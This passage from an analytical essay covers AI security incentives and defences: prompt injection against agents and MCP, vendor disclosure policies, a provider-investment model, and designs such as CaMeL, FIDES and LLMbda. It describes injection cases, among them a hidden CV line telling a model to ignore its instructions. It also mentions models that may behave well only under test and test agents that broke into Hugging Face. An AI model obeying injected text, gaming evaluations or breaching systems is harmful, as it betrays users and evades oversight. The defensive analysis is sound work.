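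Hugging Face also scans pickle files for suspicious functions, using a scanner called PickleScan. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Malicious models are rare, so nearly all warnings at that rate would be false. Coverity's customers had begun to ignore its warnings when a much smaller share of them were false. Qin and colleagues' own scanner flagged 0.7% of harmless models and caught all 92 malicious ones, but they tested it on a collection of models they had assembled themselves.

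### Agents that ship with a known weakness

An AI agent acts for its user, for example by opening web pages and sending emails. Its best-known weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them.

OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Within days, users showed that they could manipulate the agent. One did so with a web-page button that secretly copied text to the clipboard. At the launch, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, had listed safeguards that included a way to detect and block attacks quickly, a mode in which the agent has no access to the user's accounts, and another that requires the user to watch while the agent works on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025).

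Two months later, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses before criminals do. In the post, quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also acknowledged that the agent "expands the security threat surface".

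OpenAI was open about the risk and was spending money to reduce it, which is more than Anderson's theory would predict. It also asked users to do part of the work. According to The Decoder, it advised them to stay logged out where possible, check each confirmation request carefully, and give the agent narrow instructions. Herley's objection to security advice applies here. If 10 million people each spent a minute a day checking their agent's requests, that time would be worth about $880 million a year at the hourly rate Herley used. They would also lose some of the convenience they wanted from an agent.

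The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading. One difference is that a product targeted by prompt injection, unlike a person targeted by a scammer, has a maker that decides what it can do. OpenAI could have delayed the agent or given it fewer powers. Its competitors were releasing similar browsers at the time, and researchers at one of them, Brave, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to prompt injection.

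### Whose job it is to check a command

A dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows both sides of the argument about who should prevent an attack. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data, and gave it to a foundation in December 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it.

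An application can use a tool by starting a small program, called a server, on the same computer. The application passes the command for starting the server to Anthropic's MCP library, which runs it. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that many applications let outsiders influence that command. The library runs whatever command it receives, even if the command starts no server and the application gets back an error. OX ran its own commands on six live platforms and counted more than 150 million downloads of the affected software. In the coding tool Windsurf, an attacker could run a command through prompt injection alone, because the agent could add the command to its own settings without the user's approval.

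In a technical post, OX Security proposed that Anthropic change the library so that developers either choose the permitted commands in advance or set an option that explicitly allows any command. According to OX, Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour expected and saying that developers were responsible for sanitising input (removing anything dangerous from it).

According to the Model Context Protocol security policy, a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", because starting a server means running a program. The policy states that this way of connecting is not a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can do), and that whoever runs a server with fewer privileges is responsible for enforcing the limits. The Model Context Protocol guidance on good practice lists arbitrary code execution among the risks of local servers. Under this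 guidance, an application that offers one-click installation must show the user the exact command and ask for approval, and it should run the server in a sandbox.

This position is reasonable up to a point. Every major programming language has a function that runs a command, and few people blame the language when a programmer passes untrusted text to that function. GitHub's installation of MCP withstood OX's tests. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* presents this as proof that developers can secure MCP.

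But most of the others had failed to. The developers of Flowise, a tool for building agents, knew of the danger and wrote a filter for commands, but OX got around it in one step. OX argues that placing the whole burden on developers "guarantees vulnerability at scale". OX sells products that detect this problem, so it gains from alarm about it, but its successful attacks are good evidence that many developers don't do the job the protocol leaves to them. C's designers left programmers a similar job with `strcpy`.

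OX's proposed option would work much like Rust's unsafe block. Developers could still run dangerous commands, but they would have to accept the risk knowingly, and reviewers could search for the option in the code. Some developers would probably turn it on everywhere, just as flair's maintainers turned off PyTorch's restricted loader. Existing programs that rely on the current behaviour would also need changes. But one change in the library would reach every project that uses it.

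Other researchers have found faults in the protocol itself. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) identifies three: a server doesn't have to prove that it is allowed to do what it claims it can, the protocol doesn't authenticate a server's requests for text from the user's model, and trust in one component can spread to others without a check. It calls for a revised protocol. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) accepts that most people can't alter the underlying model and looks for protections outside it. It lists duties for developers, organisations, users and standards bodies, but has no separate list for the company that trains the model, even though it locates the core of the problem in the model's decisions.

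### Which flaws vendors want to hear about

Vendors also decide which flaws count as their responsibility when they write their rules for reporting flaws. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% of the vendors had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that addressed each kind of flaw, the table shows the share that accepted reports of it.

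| Kind of flaw | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Breach of an ordinary security goal, such as a data leak | 91% |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 90% |
| Inputs altered to cause a wrong result | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its own rules) | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 17% |

The market explanation predicts roughly this order, because a copied model costs the vendor money, while users and the public bear most of the harm from invented facts. But vendors also have a practical reason for it, since an engineer can patch a data leak but not every false statement. Some vendors also collect complaints about harmful output through other channels.

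Experts see the same separation in AI between those who can prevent harm and those who suffer it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They considered users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for reducing those risks. They also rated competition between developers among the most severe of 24 risks, because it can push companies to release unsafe systems. The survey collected opinions and did not measure who bears the harm.

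### Tsoy's model of a provider and its customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes mathematically how an AI provider and the businesses that use its model would divide the work of making it safe. In one example, several travel agencies compete for customers, and all use the same provider's model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly.

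They make their decisions in four stages, each with an eye to the later ones:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

An agency's cost per sale is

*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β,

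where *n* is the effective amount of safety training behind its chatbot, *a* is the cost with perfect training, *b* sets the cost of accidents, and β determines how fast training reduces them. Suppose *a* is $10, *b* is $4 and β is 1. The cost is then $14 with one unit of training, $11 with four units and $10.10 with forty. Each further unit helps less, as in Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending, which used the same kind of formula.

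The provider's training helps all the agencies, but it suits each one less well than training on that agency's own data. Each agency does enough additional training to reach the level it wants. As the provider does more training, the agencies do less, and eventually they do none.

The provider may do too little about safety because it profits from it only through higher fees. Suppose some extra training would cost the provider $6 million and be worth $1 million to each of ten agencies, or $10 million in total. If bargaining gives the provider half of each agency's gain, it would receive only $5 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be willing to pay the missing $1 million between them, but each bargains alone. OpenSSL's users were in much the same position before Heartbleed.

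The agencies have the opposite problem, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry gains nothing from their move. With ten agencies, β equal to 1 and products halfway along Tsoy's scale of similarity, the formulas imply that each agency aims for twice the safety that would maximise the industry's joint profit. That is only about 3% more than would be best for the businesses and their customers together, so the excess is mainly a problem for shareholders.

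A regulator could set a minimum level of safety. In the model, this never reduces total investment, but too strict a minimum can drive the provider out of the market. The regulator could also subsidise the provider's training and recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit, an arrangement the agencies could not make for themselves.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The formula describes frequent, limited accidents that become predictably rarer as training data grows, and rare disasters may not follow this pattern. The model also assumes that the agencies pay for accidents. If an agent leaks a customer's emails and neither the agency nor the provider has to compensate the customer, both have less reason to prevent the leak than in the model.

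### Few companies, with names to lose

Only a few companies train the most capable models, which changes some of the incentives. When one of them improves a model, all its customers benefit at once, whereas a fix for a C library reaches users only after thousands of separate companies install it. The AI companies also run their models on their own computers, so they see many attacks directly and can respond within hours. Unlike Tsoy's hypothetical provider, they have reputations to lose, because they sell under their own names to businesses that can move to a competitor, as Microsoft's customers could after the worms of 2001.

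AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and the precautions they will take. Few software vendors made similar promises about buffer overflows. But a company can change its own framework. The Next Web (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reports that the statement's organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

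Outside evaluators could reduce the lemons problem. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

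AI companies choose their own evaluators, though, as vendors did under the Common Criteria. The lack of a veto gives METR some independence, but a company could stop inviting a critical evaluator if a bad report might delay a profitable release.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater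 capabilities.

Anderson's account of the race to market does not predict this, because a company that expects the first seller to win should not voluntarily give up six weeks. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google, which released new flagship models that same month.

The delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

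If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal, the public may benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. But as a way to slow the race, the delay has the weakness of any voluntary contribution to a public good, because Anthropic bears the whole burden and can't make its competitors wait. If all the leading companies delayed by a similar amount, they would presumably postpone dangerous capabilities by much more, and each would lose less ground to the others.

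### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI may have to pay for harm that its agents caused. In July 2026, agents it was testing for skill at cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face. California sued the company on 16 November.

*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", conceding that the incident was serious but not that the company should have expected it.

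The case avoids some of the obstacles that have protected software vendors. California is not suing as a customer, so it doesn't face the kind of contractual cap on damages that Delta faced in its claim against CrowdStrike. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it can't blame a customer for installing them badly or failing to apply a patch. In this respect it is more like a bank that runs its own cash machines than a vendor of boxed software.

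Foreseeability will probably be harder to settle. Under Learned Hand's test, the court would compare the cost of stronger isolation with the harm it would have been expected to prevent. Isolating cyberattack tests is an old precaution, and a company that tests agents for this skill should expect some of them to have it. OpenAI could argue that the probability of a break-in had seemed small before the test. The next company would have a weaker argument because it would know about this case.

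A ruling against OpenAI would give AI companies a direct financial reason to contain the agents they run. It would settle much less about agents that customers run, where the provider, the application developer and the user can each point to a precaution that another failed to take.

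## Whether AI systems have an equivalent of a memory-safe language

A court can fault an AI company for skipping a precaution only if the precaution exists. The history of memory safety supports an argument in four steps:

1. A whole class of flaws comes from a system's design, not only from individual mistakes.
2. Another design rules the class out.
3. That design costs money, speed or convenience.
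4. Builders therefore put it off.

C lets a program write outside its buffers. Bounds checks and ownership rules prevent this, but both have drawbacks, and systems programmers did without them for decades. For AI systems, the doubtful part is whether a design that prevents the problem exists. The answer may differ between prompt injection, where an attacker misleads a model, and unwanted behaviour that the model learned in training. If no safer design exists, better incentives can encourage research but can't speed up adoption.

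### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. An email assistant's input might contain the developer's instructions, then the user's request, then ten emails. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model uses them only because it learned to in training. If one email contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, the model may follow it as if the user had written it.

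In December 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning by David C, one of its technical directors. It describes an AI assistant that scores CVs for a recruiter. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate, and the model does so.

Web programmers know a similar problem from SQL, the language in which programs query databases. A careless shop might look up a customer's orders like this:

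```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
```

If a visitor enters `Ann`, the database returns Ann's orders. If the visitor enters `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name and the rest becomes part of the condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everyone's orders. This is SQL injection. The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the name separately:

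```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", [name])
```

The database works out the structure of the query before it reads the name, so it only compares whatever the visitor types with the customer names in the table.

SQL injection fits the four steps well. Java's standard database interface included parameterised queries in 1997, and a hacker magazine published an early description of the attack in 1998. According to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites were protected, and better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins. David C says SQL injection is now rare in websites. That may be too optimistic, since in 2023 criminals used a SQL injection flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

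Prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection, and David C considers it dangerous to assume that it will. A database treats instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them, but a language model processes every token in the same way and has no such boundary to enforce. Developers can train a model to give priority to some parts of its input, or highlight the parts that are data, but these methods only impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

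David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special powers, which someone without those powers tricks it into using. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but they should assume that a language model will sometimes be tricked and limit what the trick can achieve. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should have no more powers than the stranger. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

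The first step of the argument therefore holds even more clearly for prompt injection than for memory errors, because even a careful developer can't write a prompt that no later text can override, whereas a careful C programmer can write a function that never overflows.

### Filters and training against attackers who adapt

The most common defences do not change the system's design. Some developers train the model to resist attacks, and others add a filter, usually a second model that looks for suspicious text. Both work much better against known attacks than against attackers who change their approach after a failure. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two studies of such attackers. In one, the attacks got past each of eight published defences more than half the time, and the other reported success rates above 90% against a collection of twelve.

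Some of those attackers had detailed knowledge of the model or the defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their automated attacker much less information. It was told only whether each attempt had worked, not which defence it faced. They tested ten defences on five models, using simulated banking, travel and office tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model.

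| Defence | Type | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on the agent's actions, partly judged by a model | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed harmless text that the agents needed, so the agents completed a quarter to a half fewer tasks. A buyer who saw only the third column would miss this and think PIGuard was perfect.

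Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models secrets to protect and ran an adaptive attacker against them for hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with only their default safety settings, leaked all their secrets. The only defence that worked was a check in ordinary program code, which inspected each answer before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works well for a known secret but would be much harder to write for harmful advice.

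Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in security. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Memory tagging also misses some errors, but a failed attack may crash the program and alert its developers, whereas an attacker can often send another email after a filter blocks the first.

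### CaMeL and the file for Bob

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, assumes that a model will be fooled, so it puts the boundary that the model lacks into the surrounding program. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Someone else may have written part of those notes.

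CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model sees the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```python
notes   = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title   = ask_quarantined_model("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
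```

The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools. It can only return a value of the kind the program asked for, such as an email address. A special interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, then runs the program line by line.

| Step | What a malicious sentence in the notes could change |
|---|---|
| Find the notes | Nothing |
| Extract the address | The address, to any other valid one |
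| Extract the title | The title |
| Fetch the document | Which document the program fetches |
| Send the email | The recipient and the attachment, but not the fact that the program sends one email |

The trusted plan fixes the steps and their order. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox or delete the user's files, it has no effect, because the plan has no such step.

The plan sets the steps but not the values used in them, such as Bob's address. An attacker could replace that address with another, and the assistant would send the document there. Willison proposed this two-model arrangement in 2023, and CaMeL's designers later pointed out the gap.

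CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted. Before running `send_email`, the interpreter checks a rule, for example that the recipient must be a known contact or that the user must approve the address. If the check fails, the email isn't sent, even if the quarantined model was completely fooled.

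Some attacks remain possible. If the malicious sentence changes only the title, and Bob is allowed to read the other document, Bob gets the wrong file. If the user had asked for a summary of the notes, the quarantined model could write a false one, and no rule about recipients would catch it. The protection also depends on somebody writing good rules. Willison worries about asking ordinary users to write them, and about people getting so many approval requests that they approve them all.

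The loss of usefulness looked small at first. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and attacks, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). Later tests have been less favourable. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's rules halved the number of banking tasks it completed. In the AutoDojo tests, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but lost the most usefulness on four of the five models.

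Small models also often can't write the program. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 freely available models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of cases.

### Requests that leave the action open

Part of the loss comes from what people ask agents to do. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much of the task the agent has to take from outside text. "Change my address", followed by the new address, specifies everything. For "Pay this bill", the agent has to get the amount and the recipient from the bill. For a request to do everything on a to-do list, it has to get even the actions from the list. Without any defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43% of the time for the first kind of request, 64% for the second and 88% for the third.

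A parameterised query works because the programmer knows in advance which part is the instruction. But someone who gives an agent a to-do list wants it to treat the list as instructions. An attacker's line in that list can look just like the others, so no filter can recognise it by its form. Designs that restrict the agent's actions stop most of these attacks, but often by giving the agent only tools that read, which also prevents it from doing the user's tasks.

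A programmer can write almost any C program in Rust, with unsafe blocks for the awkward parts, but developers who adopt a design like CaMeL have to give up some of what they wanted the agent to do, or ask the user to approve it. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations who acknowledge that their designs limit agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

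The second step of the argument is therefore partly true for prompt injection. A safer design exists for agents with a clear job and a short list of tools, but nobody has one yet for an assistant meant to do anything its user might want.

### Later designs and their adoption

Several newer designs balance safety and usefulness differently. Nakayama's CapLite decides which state-changing actions the agent will take before the agent reads any outside text, and allows one only if the user stated whom and what it affects. It no longer relies on a model to write a program or a set of rules. None of the 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, and with the small models tested, CapLite completed about as many tasks under attack as CaMeL (29.0% against 27.2%) with less than a fifth of the tokens. However, it would refuse to send Bob's file because the user didn't state Bob's address.

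*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a looser approach, in which one agent reads the untrusted material and passes short hints to a second agent, which acts. Short hints leave little room for an attack, and the pair keeps much of the original agent's usefulness. But the design has no formal guarantee, and a cleverer attack might get through.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they have to plan before they know what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL for such agents that uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A similar version of FIDES, a related Microsoft design, used far more tokens because it calls its planner again at every step. In the tests, a fake cookie notice could still fool the agent into clicking.

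CaMeL also had gaps in its tracking. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though anyone who sees its value can tell that the balance is high. The privileged model writes the program, so an attacker can't easily add such code, but a security guarantee shouldn't depend on that difficulty.

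Their own system, LLMbda, closes these gaps with a computer-checked proof. Roughly, the proof shows that changing the secret inputs can't change what the program releases publicly, and that changing the untrusted inputs can't change what it treats as trusted, except where the developer has explicitly allowed it. The proof covers the program that calls the model, so it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. It doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether the program finishes. An agent built this way resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and did about as well on banking tasks as CaMeL with its rules turned off.

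FIDES has come closest to everyday use. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) designed it at Microsoft, and in May 2026 the company added it to its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. One report contains a hidden request to publish the project's passwords. The request may trick the agent into opening the password file, but FIDES labels the contents private. The tool that posts comments accepts only public material, so the agent can't post the passwords unless a person approves the comment.

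The feature is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. If a developer forgets to label a data source, the feature treats its data as trusted and public. Rust's compiler, by contrast, checks everything unless the programmer marks an exception. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should switch to the stricter default. It also reports that most agents in use still rely on a warning in the prompt or a handmade list of permitted actions. Microsoft gives no count and is promoting its own alternative, but nothing suggests that these designs are already common.

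This looks like the usual delay in adopting security practices, and AI vendors have the same reasons for it as other software makers. But CaMeL is less than two years old, and its drawbacks are larger than those of bounds checks. A company that has not adopted it may be waiting for a better version, which would be sensible while the designs are improving this quickly.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' association, expects to combine methods. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), it accepts that CaMeL gives firm guarantees where filters offer only probabilities, but doubts that such controls alone can balance security and usefulness. It also passes on a simpler rule for risky uses, that no agent should have access to private data, read untrusted text and be able to send messages out all at once. Bob's request needs all three. A developer could still follow the rule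 by letting the agent send mail only to approved addresses, which needs no new technology.

### Unwanted behaviour that a model has learned

A model can also misbehave because of what it learned in training, even when its input contains no text from an attacker. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. One common method is safety fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on example requests and good responses, including refusals.

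*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares safety fine-tuning with adding security to a finished system. Its example is internet routing. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours originally had no way to check. A dishonest operator can announce a false route and divert other people's traffic. Replacing the whole system would be very expensive, so engineers add checks on top, and gaps remain. Fine-tuning also leaves gaps, because a model can respond to far more inputs than any set of examples covers. For example, a model that refuses a request in English may comply with the same request in another language.

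They also compare searching for ways around a model's training with searching for unknown software flaws. Both take far fewer resources than defence. By their account, one well-known phrase telling a model to ignore its instructions kept working on OpenAI's models for 22 months. Testing also has limits, because a model could recognise a test and behave well during it, as some malicious programs do when they detect that they are running in a security laboratory.

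Williams-King and colleagues conclude that developers should build safety in from the beginning and use formal methods where failure would be catastrophic. They point to NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program and reduced its error rate to 0.01 per thousand lines, or about four errors in the whole program. At the usual rate they cite, 15 to 50 per thousand lines, a program of that size would contain between 6,000 and 20,000 errors.

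The lack of an exact specification may be a bigger obstacle to making AI systems safe than the late addition of safety measures. Google added bounds checks to hundreds of millions of lines of finished C++, and they work. This was possible because "outside the buffer" has an exact meaning that a program can test at every access. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harmful advice or of a model that pursues the wrong goal, and developers would need one even if they designed a model for safety from its first day of training.

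*Security Mindset*, a 2022 forum essay by someone who had worked in computer security since 2000, draws broader lessons for alignment. Every year, the writer tested the same organisation's website and reported the same flaw, which let an attacker insert code into a page. The developers had always extended a filter to block the previous year's examples, but they never encoded text so that browsers could not run it, which would have solved the problem. The essay compares this with airport security, which made travellers take off their shoes and give up their liquids. Such rules are based on past attacks, and an intelligent attacker finds one they don't cover.

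But the author also defends such lists of bad examples, because the software industry needed many of them before it understood the right fix. Alignment researchers may not get that chance if an early failure of a very capable system is also the last. This is a serious difference from SQL injection, which became manageable after a decade of break-ins that society could withstand.

The essay says that after years of trying, its author could make only about 80% of the kinds of vulnerability in web applications impossible for developers to introduce. Buffer overflows disappeared from these applications when developers no longer had direct access to memory. The author found that the strength of leaders' support for security best predicted how many flaws an organisation had. One company threatened to dismiss anyone who marked a security flaw as closed without fixing it.

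The author also argues that alignment is far harder than software security, and that people should expect disaster by default from a powerful system with the wrong goals, but presents this as intuition. Twenty years of insecure websites show that organisations neglect known precautions, but not how a future model will behave.

### The missing fix

The main objection to the analogy is that programmers had a fix for memory errors and didn't use it, whereas no comparable fix is known for unwanted behaviour that a model has learned. Even a company with perfect incentives, no old code and well-trained staff couldn't buy one, so blaming slow adoption would be a mistake.

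The objection is right about most of the sixty-year delay, but one part of that history resembles alignment. Before Rust, kernel developers had no practical way to rule out use-after-free errors and relied on tests and mitigations. Alignment may be at that stage, in which case the comparison supports funding research and using imperfect protections in the meantime. It is not evidence about whether the research will succeed.

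Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's AI products by attacking them. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, they conclude that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They consider it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety, and cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will bring it out. They therefore recommend that developers repeatedly test and repair their systems to make attacks cost more than they are worth, and say that governments can help with regulation.

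Bullwinkel and colleagues are still fairly optimistic and expect prompt injections to become like "the buffer overflows of the early 2000s", which layers of defence have since largely brought under control. That comparison is less comforting than they intend, because after more than 15 years of such defences, memory errors still made up most of the flaws Microsoft fixed each year.

Supporters of provable guarantees reply that endless repair isn't good enough when a single failure could be catastrophic. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a general scheme that combines a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a program that checks a proof that the system will have only those effects. Bengio also co-wrote the paper on fine-tuning.

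For memory safety, engineers have all three parts. The relevant "world" is the computer's memory, the rule fits in a sentence, and a compiler or proof checker verifies that the program follows it. For an AI system that gives medical advice or negotiates a contract, nobody can supply the model of the world or the rule. A proof based on a poor model of the world could also give false confidence.

The testers and the supporters of proof can both be right if their claims are narrowed. Rust guarantees that a program is free of most memory errors but does not prevent logic errors, so the work of securing a Rust program is never complete either. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output. CaMeL and LLMbda are built on the same assumption about the model that reads untrusted input, and they limit what its output can do.

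These designs protect less well against a model that has learned the wrong goal, because they trust the model that writes the plan. Such a model could include steps to leak a file in its plan. The rules on each tool would still stop it from sending the file to a stranger. But an agent that runs a company's servers needs permission to delete data and change passwords, so it could do great damage without breaking any rule about where information may go.
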